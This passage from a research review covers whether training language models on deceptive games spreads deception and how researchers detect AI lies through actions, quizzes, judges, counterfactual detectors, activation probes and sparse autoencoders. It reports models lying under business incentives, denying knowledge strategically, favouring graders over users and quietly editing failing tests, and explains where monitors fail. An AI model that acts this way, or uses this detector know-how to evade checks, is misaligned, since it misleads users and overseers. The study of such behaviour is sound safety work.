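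None of these experiments trained a language model to win a deceptive game and then measured its honesty in other work. Sarkar and colleagues trained impostors to mislead crewmates, but tested them only in Among Us. The networks in Rescue the General can only play that game. The closest result is from KnownLieBench, where training on deception made a model better at deceiving but no more likely to deceive. That is mildly reassuring, but the result comes from customer service conversations rather than a game.

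A model that scores well in Werewolf may have learned to lie only in Werewolf, to lie whenever lying helps it, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Each of these strategies wins the same games, so we can't tell them apart by the training reward.

Researchers have begun to develop a theory of which of these traits would spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which sufficiently varied training can make a general habit of thinking about reward dominant, even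 if the habit starts out very rare.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates. If all of them use Werewolf, each update can reinforce both tricks that work only in Werewolf and a general habit of lying when it helps. If the developer spreads the updates evenly over 100 deceptive games, training can reinforce each game's own tricks only about ten times, but it can still reinforce the general habit 1,000 times. By this reasoning, training on a large and varied collection of deceptive games would be more dangerous than training on a single game, although the collection would make a better test.

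The evidence that models learn such general habits is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of one model from different stages of its training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

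Telling the model that it is playing a game might limit the spread of deception. If the prompt explains that everyone has agreed to play Werewolf and that lying is part of the game, a model that lies only with permission can win as often as one that lies whenever lying helps, so training doesn't push it towards lying without permission. If the prompt instead asks for honesty but the rules reward lying, the model that lies only with permission loses, and training does push it that way. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related argument that training may strengthen the motivations behind an answer along with the answer itself.

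Developers already use this idea in a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly allows behaviour that they don't want elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the technique can help well-intentioned models earn nearly as much reward as models that care only about succeeding in training. It is unclear whether it works for deceptive games. In *LieCraft*, Qwen2.5 was far more willing to defect in a fantasy quest than in an insurance office, so some models do respond to the setting. But Qwen2.5 had not been trained on the game, and a model that had practised lying in the fantasy quest might behave differently in the office.

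To test this directly, researchers could train identical copies of one model, some as Werewolves, some as Villagers and some on a game without deception, using the same number of updates. Only half of the Werewolves would get a prompt that permits lying. The researchers would then compare how often each copy misleads people or other agents in ordinary tasks, such as those in *DecepEval*. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 700 independent answers from each group, and several training runs would be necessary because identical copies can develop differently. Repeating the experiment with Werewolf rewritten as an office dispute would show whether realistic settings make the deception carry over more to other tasks.

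## Detecting deception from messages, actions and beliefs

To find out whether training has made a model more deceptive, researchers need a way to recognise deception. A transcript is rarely enough, because a lie and an honest mistake can use the same words. Researchers therefore compare the message with the true state of the world, the sender's later action, the sender's private plan, what the sender says it believes when asked separately, or what the listener comes to believe.

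### Five comparisons for one message

Suppose it is a lean day, the north road is open and a flood has closed the south road. A lying scout reports that the south road is open. A paltering scout truthfully says that it took the south road yesterday without trouble. A silent scout says nothing when the traveller announces that it will go south. A mistaken scout has misread its photograph and sincerely reports that the south road is open. Each scout later walks to town too, so its choice of road is further evidence.

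| Compared with the message | Lie | Misleading truth | Silence | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state of the roads | Caught | Missed | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
| Scout's later action | Caught, since it walks north | Missed | Missed | Cleared, since it walks south |
| Scout's private plan | Caught if written down | Caught if written down | Caught if written down | Cleared |
| Scout's belief when asked separately | Caught | Missed | Missed | Cleared |
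| Traveller's belief | Caught if the traveller believes it | Caught if the traveller draws the false conclusion | Caught only by comparison with an honest report | Wrongly flagged |

Measuring the traveller's belief detects the most kinds of deception, and this measure also best matched people's judgements when Abdulhai and colleagues compared several. But it wrongly counts the mistaken scout as a deceiver. Researchers can fix this by privately asking both the scout and the traveller which road is open. The lying, paltering and silent scouts know that it is the north road, whereas the mistaken scout believes, like the traveller, that it is the south road.

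Those two answers still don't show that the scout caused the false belief. The silent scout's traveller had already decided to go south. To hold the scout responsible, researchers would have to rerun the scenario with a scout that mentions the flood and see whether the traveller changes its route.

Comparing a message with the facts also requires knowing what the message means. In the hiring experiment by Lin and colleagues, the networks invented their own code, so a signal of 1 could mean a strong student or a weak one. The researchers therefore measured honesty as

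|φ(1 | strong) − φ(1 | weak)|,

where φ(1 | strong) is the probability that the professor sends a 1 for a strong student. A professor that sends a 1 for every strong student and half the weak ones scores 0.5. Swapping the two signals leaves the score unchanged. A professor whose letters carry no information scores zero, even if the company has learned to ignore them and believes nothing false. The formula therefore measures how informative the letters are, which isn't quite the same as honesty.

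### Promises, plans and actions

When a message states the sender's own plans, researchers can compare it with what the sender then does. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game in which agents announce how many tokens they will contribute to their group. A classifier extracts a number from each message, converting vague promises of a high, medium or low contribution to about 17.5, 11 and 3.5 tokens. A promise counts as deceptive if the contribution differs from it by more than 5 tokens or by more than 25%. An agent that says "about 15" and gives 12 is therefore not counted as deceptive, but one that promises a high contribution and gives 13 is, even though it may not have meant 17.5.

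A broken promise can also be a change of mind, and the private plans from the repeated promise games help distinguish this from deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, call a broken promise premeditated if the announcement already differed from the plan, and impulsive if the two matched. The plans also reveal lies that don't show in the actions. For example, an agent may lie by announcing the cheap dish while planning to order the expensive one, then keep its promise by ordering the cheap one after hearing the other agents.

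In games with more than two actions, the paper's text and formula can classify the same behavior differently. Suppose an agent plans to contribute nothing, announces 5 tokens and contributes 3. According to the text, this isn't premeditated, because the agent didn't act as planned. The formula classifies it as premeditated, because it only requires the announcement to differ from both the plan and the action.

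Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan is itself model output and may not reflect the process that produced the model's choice. The same caveat applies to the one-shot promise games, where they had GPT-5.1 rate, on a five-level scale, how aware each agent seemed of its deception.

### Checking what the agent knows

A customer-service agent that wrongly denies 10 refunds out of 100 hasn't lied if it misread the policy all 10 times. To distinguish lies from such mistakes, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) quizzes the agent before the customer arrives.

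The KnownLieBench benchmark has 112 cases in eight areas of customer service. Each case is based on a law or a company's published policy. In 64 cases the customer is entitled to what they ask for, and in the other 48 the company is right to refuse. Before each conversation, the model takes a quiz in which it reads the policy and the customer's record and states what the customer is entitled to. The quiz prompt specifies that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. The researchers score only the cases in which the customer has a valid claim and the model recognised it in the quiz. The 48 cases without a valid claim show whether a model passes the quiz by always answering that the claim is valid.

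The model then handles the case under one of three prompts. The honest control instructs it to resolve the request accurately. The incentive prompt gives it a private business goal, such as avoiding cash refunds by any available means, without mentioning lying. The third prompt instructs it to deny the customer's claim and invent a reason. Each case also has three levels of customer trust, for a total of 1,008 conversations per model and 18,144 across all 18.

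The table shows six of the models. The last three columns give the share of scored conversations in which the model made a false claim, averaged over the three levels of trust.

| Model | Valid claims recognised in the quiz | Honest control | Incentive only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.2% | 0% | 0% | 17.1% |
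| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 89.9% | 0% | 23.8% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |

GLM-5.2's results show why the quiz matters. The model told no lies under the incentive, but it failed to recognise about 11% of valid claims. If it had repeated those errors to customers, a benchmark without the quiz could have recorded a deception rate of 11%.

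The honest control matters just as much, because a model can pass a quiz and still get confused in a long conversation. In the control, the 16 models with reported figures each had a false-claim rate of 2.1% or less, so confusion can't explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro made false claims in half of its conversations when it had an incentive to.

The quiz verifies only that the model knows what the customer is entitled to. It doesn't cover invented fees, deadlines or technical obstacles, which also count as false claims. In about a third of the conversations where the agent lied under the incentive, it also mentioned the customer's real entitlement. Leaving out these conversations lowers the average rate from 21.9% to 14.7% among the 15 models whose conversations the researchers kept.

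A GPT-5.1 judge identifies false claims and must support each with a quotation that software can find in the agent's messages. On 60 conversations, the judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time, but people rejected about 9% of the lies it reported. A deception rate of 1% or 2% is therefore hard to distinguish from judging errors.

The customers were also AI agents and could look up the policy. For the 11 models that lied most, customers with low initial trust caught 72% of the lies told under the incentive, while customers with high initial trust caught 32%. The agents lied to both groups at about the same rate. A benchmark that counted only the lies customers noticed would measure the customers' suspicion as well as the agents' honesty.

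### Labelling one statement at a time

A quiz works for a single question with a known answer, but a speech in Werewolf may mix true claims with hints and omissions. In *WOLF*, Agarwal and colleagues therefore had speakers and listeners label every statement. The speaker labels its statement honest or deceptive, then records its confidence in that label and whether it used omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. It also explains its answer, which might reveal that it was unsure rather than deceptive.

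Listeners fill in the same form, and each keeps a running suspicion score from 0 to 1 that gives 70% of the weight to the newest statement and 30% to earlier ones. If Dan's suspicion of Ada is 0.2 and her latest statement scores 0.8, his score rises to 0.62.

These scores hardly separate the statements that speakers called deceptive from those they called honest. In a pair with one of each, the deceptive statement scores higher only 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Listeners flagged 51% of the statements labelled honest but only 40% of those labelled as fabrications. Agarwal and colleagues write that fabrications were easier to catch, but these figures suggest they were harder.

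The labels are unreliable. Speakers reportedly called 69% of their statements deceptive, but the breakdown by type gives 40% (284 of 710). Listeners' reported accuracy is 52%, but the counts of right and wrong judgements give 57%. Many honest players also apparently counted hedging as deception, so a more informative test would ask each speaker whom it believes to be a Werewolf before it speaks, then compare the answer with what it tells the group.

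*Four Bridges* detects deception without asking players whether they were honest. In this game, four agents choose between three rooms with food and one deadly room, and only one agent knows which room is deadly. Three judge models label what each message claims or proposes, without knowing the players' roles or which room is deadly. A fixed program then combines the labels with the game's records. If the informed agent proposed the deadly room to someone, the program records a lure. It has separate categories for false statements, withholding the information, and bluffs in which the agent offers to take the deadly room and then goes elsewhere.

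All three judges' labels led to the same category in 346 of 392 runs. Three people who classified 24 of the runs agreed with the program 85% of the time on average. The separate categories are useful because the overall deception rate includes agents that stayed silent. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 both had a rate of 100%, but Grok mostly withheld the information while Claude mostly proposed the deadly room to others.

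Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a deception-detecting model flagged 89% of the responses that people called deceptive, and people agreed with 94% of its flags. But the comparison excluded responses that people found unclear, so it provides little evidence about cases where people dispute the sender's intent.

*LH-Deception* (2025) offers some evidence that a judge can tell errors from lies. Its judge excused a small arithmetic mistake but flagged a number that an agent had inflated tenfold and defended with a false formula. A human expert agreed with 15 of the judge's 16 decisions. They disagreed about a proposed threshold, which the judge called a falsification and the expert considered harmless. With so few decisions, the judge's true error rate could be from about 1% to 28%.

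### Offers that look good only if believed

An agent in a negotiation needs a warning of deception before it accepts an offer, without seeing the other side's private plan or next move. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that gives such warnings in Diplomacy, using the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves.

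Suppose Austria asks Italy for help with an attack and promises to stay away from Italy's border. Software first converts the message into the moves Austria requests and the moves it promises. Cicero then supplies the move Italy would otherwise make, and the detector examines what Austria might do instead of keeping its promise. The detector calculates three warning signs from the estimated values of these combinations of moves.

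| Sign | Question | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | How much does Italy gain by accepting if Austria keeps its promise? | uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ) | 30 − 24 = 6 |
| Switch | How much does Italy lose if it accepts and Austria breaks its promise? | uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ) | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| Edge | How much does a treacherous Austria gain from Italy's acceptance? | uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) | 28 − 19 = 9 |

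Here i is Italy, j is Austria and u is a player's estimated value. A letter with a hat is a move in the proposal, and the same letter without a hat is the move that player would otherwise make. In this invented example, Italy stands to gain 6 points if the offer is honest and ends up 18 points worse off if it isn't. A small neural network combines the three numbers with a representation of the message's wording to decide whether to flag the offer.

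Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of the messages as lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual detector | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| The same, with extraction errors corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
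| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing proposed moves with Cicero's predictions | 14.7% | 6.5% |

The counterfactual detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 45.5% of all messages when asked directly. Since 8% of the messages were lies, its precision was barely better than that of random flagging. It tended to treat any difference between a proposal and Cicero's predicted moves as deceit, although a player often has several reasonable moves. It is a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might do much better.

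The detector missed 61 lies, and 41 of these contained no proposal that it could evaluate. By the researchers' keyword count, only 286 of the 842 lies in the full set of games were about moves. The detector's one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia, which Germany honored although it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. The three signs measure how tempting betrayal would be, and an honest player can face the same temptation. The message's wording may help with such cases. It is unclear how much the three signs contribute, because the main comparison doesn't include the same network without them.

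On a larger collection of games involving people and Cicero, the detector flagged 1.4% of messages, and reviewers confirmed 72.7% of those as deceptive. The reviewers compared promises with final moves, so they may have counted some changes of mind as deception. The method is also hard to use outside games, because few negotiations there come with a good estimate of what each outcome is worth to each side.

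### Agents as lie detectors

Most agents will have to judge each other's reports without a special detector. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests of how well Claude models do this.

In the first test, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so the liar eventually contradicts the others.

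Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Suppose the north road takes 50 minutes and the south road 40. Two honest scouts report 40 minutes for the south road and a liar reports 100. The average is 60, so a listener that trusts everyone goes north, while one that has identified the liar ignores the false report and goes south.

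As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally behaved more like a strategy that learns who lies and less like one that trusts everyone. The scripted liar was an easy opponent in one respect, because it didn't choose when to lie. A strategic liar would lie only about roads that no other scout could see.

The companion test penalises the opposite mistake. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, but individual members hold private facts that should be enough to identify the right one. The group can choose correctly only if a member speaks up and the others believe it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every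 time. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, random voting would pick the right option 31% of the time, so groups of several of the other models did no better than chance.

Making agents more suspicious in general would help with the lying scout but do harm in the groups, because a suspicious listener gives less weight to a claim that nobody else supports. Among the scouts, that claim is probably the lie, since the other scouts have seen the same road and their disagreement is evidence against the liar. In the group, it is the fact that everyone needs, and the other members' silence about it isn't evidence because they have never seen it.

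An agent therefore has to judge each source by its record and by whether others could have contradicted it. Anthropic notes that human institutions make similar distinctions, as when courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents often meet with no record of each other's past behaviour. Still, Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so better judgement can reduce both kinds of error.

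*Four Bridges* shows how misplaced suspicion can do harm. Among 237 agents that received a warning from an honest, informed agent, 44% of those that questioned the warning entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the rest. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 10%. Doubt may not explain the whole gap, because a vague warning could both prompt questions and be too unclear to follow.

### Changing the payoff or the listener

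Even when researchers verify that an agent knew the truth, they may not know why it said something false. It might have been trying to mislead, following what it took to be an order, playing a role, or repeating a habit from training. Researchers can narrow down the reason by rerunning the same situation with one thing changed.

Suppose the scout names the wrong road on 40 of 100 lean days. Researchers then replay those days with the same photographs but the payoffs of a full day, and the scout names the wrong road on only three. The lean-day payoffs would then account for most of its false reports.

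The researchers could then restore the lean-day payoffs and tell the scout that the traveller has already seen both roads. A lie can no longer change where the traveller goes, so a scout that lies to mislead has no reason to continue. A scout that keeps naming the wrong road may have learned to do so whenever it sees lean-day payoffs, regardless of what the traveller believes.

*Four Bridges* includes two such changes. In the first, the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. In the second, they told the informed agent that the deadly room was permanently fatal. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 100% to 76%, while the other models stayed within ten percentage points of their earlier rates, though 49 runs per model could easily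 miss a real change of that size.

The models apparently responded more to what the others knew than to the harm they might suffer. Some also changed how they deceived. Models made outright false statements in only one of the original runs, but in 42 runs after the announcement, 28 of them with Grok 4.6. In nearly all of these, the informed agent denied knowing which room was deadly when the others asked. Switching from silence to denial once silence stops working looks strategic. But the announcement changed both what the informed agent expected and what the others asked, so telling only the uninformed agents would help separate the two effects.

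Neither change affected what the informed agent could earn by deceiving. An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points, and two that share a room earn 1 each. If everyone avoids the deadly room, two of the four agents have to share, so an agent that is as likely to share as any other averages 1.5 points. If someone else enters the deadly room, the other three can each have a food room and earn 2. Giving agents 2 points each even when they share would remove this half-point advantage, so an agent that deceived others for points should then stop.

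Matched runs also have limits. A model that recognises the test may behave well in every version. An incentive might also change how a model interprets a policy and lead it to believe its own false claim. KnownLieBench can't rule this out, because its quiz comes before the incentive. Researchers could copy the conversation just after the false claim and give the quiz to the copy. A correct answer would be good evidence that the agent still knew the truth, but a wrong one would be ambiguous, because the agent might believe the false claim or might be lying again to stay consistent.

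## Detecting deception from a model's internal activity

When an agent repeats a false claim under questioning, its words can't show whether it is mistaken or lying. Researchers with access to the model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If these differ reliably between lies and sincere statements, a detector could tell the two apart even when the wording is identical.

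### Probes and features

A language model passes text through a series of layers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, has 40 layers, each of which produces 5,120 numbers per token. A linear probe converts one such list of numbers into an estimated probability of deception:

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, with two activations, h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1 give σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

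To train the probe, researchers run the model on text they have labelled honest or deceptive, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the deceptive examples get high scores. This doesn't change the model. They can then apply the same formula to new messages. The probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be deception.

Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive message scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two deceptive messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the deceptive message scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

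A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Its training doesn't require labelled examples of deception. A language model usually labels each feature from the text that activates it most strongly. Researchers can measure how active a feature is, or steer the model under study by strengthening or suppressing the feature while the model writes.

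### The Among Us sandbox

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) presents a text version of the game, built to measure and detect deception. Five crewmates play against two impostors. At each step, an agent summarises what it remembers, reasons privately and picks an action, such as moving, killing or speaking. The impostors' prompt includes an instruction to choose their words carefully in meetings, but no examples of deceptive strategies.

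The researchers score skill with Elo ratings, as in chess. Each model has a deception rating for its games as an impostor and a detection rating for its games as a crewmate, both starting at 1,500. An impostor rated Rᵢ that faces crewmates with an average rating of R꜀ has an expected chance of winning of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R꜀ − Rᵢ)/400)).

An impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is its expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates averaging 1,500 has an expected chance of 0.64, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it loses.

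In 2,054 games between 18 models, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher deception ratings than the others, but similar detection ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier progress improves deception more than detection. The scoring may explain part of this gap. An impostor is half of its team and a crewmate only a fifth, so a crewmate's skill has less effect on whether its team wins, and detection ratings will tend to be closer together. Impostors also win if the game reaches 50 steps, so a crew that is slow at its tasks raises the impostors' deception ratings.

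The probes used Phi-4's activations from layer 20. GPT-4o-mini labelled each action in the game for lying and deception after seeing the player's role and private reasoning. The training examples came from outside the game. In one set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest before it answered factual questions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report that probes trained on such data consistently exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 in the game, even when they scored only the deceptive statement, not the reasoning behind it. A probe trained on RepEng, another set of contrasting examples, reached 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying.

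These are striking results for probes that had never seen the game, but the probes could score well by detecting the player's role instead of lying. The prompt states the role, and the model retains that information as it writes. If impostors made two of every seven statements and lied in half of them, while crewmates never lied, a detector that recognised only the role would reach an AUROC of 0.92 for lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probes might work for such uninteresting reasons. Comparing impostors' lies with the same impostors' true statements would prevent a detector from scoring well by recognising the role alone.

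The probes did not work on TruthfulQA, a set of true and false answers with no instruction to be dishonest. The researchers suggest that the model wasn't trying to deceive there. When they gave it the start of a false answer about crossing your eyes, for example, it completed the answer truthfully by saying that the eyes would get tired and sore. A probe that doesn't respond to falsehood alone would help separate lies from mistakes. But a probe that detected only instructions to be dishonest would also fail on TruthfulQA.

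The researchers also tested sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.3 70B, choosing those whose activation differed most between the "pretend you're honest" and "pretend you're dishonest" examples. A feature labelled as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, and one labelled "acts of deception and dishonesty" reached 0.851. Four other honesty features scored exactly 0.5. A feature for contexts involving deception scored 0.182, so it was usually more active in crewmates, perhaps because they were discussing other players' lies.

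Steering with the best features did not make impostors more honest. Small adjustments changed nothing, and large ones produced nonsense. A feature can accompany deception without causing it, and suppressing such a feature won't stop the model from lying.

### Labels that miss the lies

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested features in a game modelled on Secret Hitler, with an unenforced law against lying. The model reads a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds, in which it is the Fascist Leader. In the sixth round, the other players nominate it for president and ask directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The model then writes one speech.

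All 38 models lied at least once, but this is weak evidence about any one of them. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the researchers lost some records when a hosting platform closed. Grok 3 lied in 2 of its 10 trials, and a model that lies 20% of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. The count of 38 therefore doesn't show the large differences in how often the models lied. The prompt also begins with an order to play ruthlessly to win.

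In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy responded reliably. The researchers then adjusted more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game about snails and slugs. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked.

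An appendix reports exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the model's writing. Strengthening a feature associated with people falling for tricks made the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly. The researchers found no practical way to use this feature to prevent lies.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso picked features by their activity on honest and dishonest examples, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the features' labels for words such as "deception". Both found that many features with relevant labels are useless as detectors, and neither could steer a model into honest play. The automatic labels are therefore a poor guide to which features detect deception, even if the activations contain useful information.

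DeLeeuw and colleagues found some support for this in a second experiment, with 149 prompts about insider trading. They could separate responses that made the illegal trade from refusals without using labels. However, the most informative features concerned securities regulation and trade-execution code, so the pattern may distinguish trading from refusing to trade rather than lies from honest statements.

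### Rare lies and false alarms

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It raises 19 true alarms and 49 false ones, so 72% of its alarms are false. In a game where 300 of 1,000 messages are deceptive, the same detector, with the same AUROC and error rates, would raise 285 true alarms and 35 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be correct.

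Whether 49 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the alarms are used. If researchers only review the flagged messages, they can read 68 instead of 1,000 and still find all but one of the deceptive ones. If each alarm leads to a fine or ends a negotiation, agents are penalized for 49 honest messages.

AUROC also summarises performance over every possible threshold, including those that raise too many false alarms to be useful. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by agents that use tools, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. These false-alarm rates are per turn. If the errors were independent, an honest ten-turn conversation would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% setting.

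### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

All of these figures depend on researchers having labelled the examples correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception. They use the term for behaviour that an AI system chooses because it will produce a false belief in someone else.

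Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player's bluff is not a reflex, because the player would act differently if the opponent were likely to see through it. A model playing Werewolf might deny being a Werewolf whenever anyone accuses it, just because accused players in its training data usually do. To test this, researchers could tell the model that the moderator has already revealed its role to everyone. If it still denies being a Werewolf, its denials probably don't depend on what the other players believe.

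The model may also be playing a character. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, in which a secret service agent must reassure the president about a security breach. Gemini wrote the scene like fiction, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When they asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. A Werewolf player that falsely says "I'm a Villager" is like an actor, since everyone has agreed to a game that involves lying. But the other players don't know which statements are false, and they vote based on what they believe. The statement can therefore meet the functional definition of deception even if the model regards the game as fiction. It is unclear whether a probe trained on such statements would respond when a model deceives someone outside a game.

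A third possibility is that the prompt changes what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it usually kept that identity even after they told it to stop role-playing. When the prompt said "pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the identity when asked, so its claim to be Qwen in the first case may have been sincere. This is less of a problem in Werewolf, where the prompt states the role plainly. But a Werewolf whose only memory is a summary of earlier discussion might forget its role after claiming to be the Seer for several rounds, and come to treat the claim as true.

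### Ways around the labelling problem

Researchers could instead detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce, and they can extend the method to other kinds of deception by asking follow-up questions and checking whether the answers are false. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising. However, it still requires researchers to know what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line in a role-play should count as false.

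The model's written reasoning can settle some cases, since a Werewolf that writes "I'll claim to be the Seer so that they exile Cleo" clearly intends to deceive. But if all the deceptive examples come from such cases, a detector could score well just by recognising the language of plotting, and researchers can't tell whether it works on deception that the model never puts into words.

Researchers can also train a model to hold a particular belief and then deny it. This provides more examples of lying, but the model may learn only to give the wrong answer. Researchers must still check whether the model holds the belief, which is especially hard if they have trained it never to reveal that belief.

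Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents that act, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. An agent that tells a partner the tests passed and then quietly edits the failing test provides better evidence of deception than two inconsistent answers in a chat. But real tasks also allow more explanations for the same behaviour. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but point out that nobody can confirm this without reliable examples of strategic deception.

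In an appendix, they suggest a test that doesn't require labels for individual statements. Two equally capable players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. Detecting a rise to a 60% win rate would take about 200 games. A detector that only recognised Werewolves, not lies, would also pass, so the researchers recommend trying it in related games. A variant in which Villagers also need to lie would be especially informative.

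### New kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests whether detectors work on many kinds of lie. It varies both the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about, such as the world, the user or the model itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) applied several probes to four of the Liars' Bench datasets. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe on activations from Mistral Small 3.1, taken a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the layers. The last column gives the results for probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

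| What the model does | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The activations contain information that separates the examples, but a probe trained on other lies mostly misses it. An AUROC of 0.13 is worse than chance, meaning the probe scored honest answers higher than lies 87% of the time. Reversing the scores would help on that dataset but ruin the results on the first one. Sparse autoencoder features did about as well as the raw activations.

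The labelling problem may account for some of this. For their Qwen experiment, Smith and colleagues used the false-identity dataset, where the model may believe what it says. A denial of dangerous knowledge may be a trained refusal. The near-perfect probes in the last column could also have learned cues specific to one dataset.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to say whether they had lied, instead of training separate probes. They collected lies in 12 settings, trained Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors had apparently learned the surface features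 of each setting. The labels were also uncertain, since a GPT-5 judge changed about a quarter of them on review.

The best results so far come from a much broader training set. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI gathered 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including games in the Among Us sandbox. Their target is any statement that the model believes to be false. Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. After an agent acts, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

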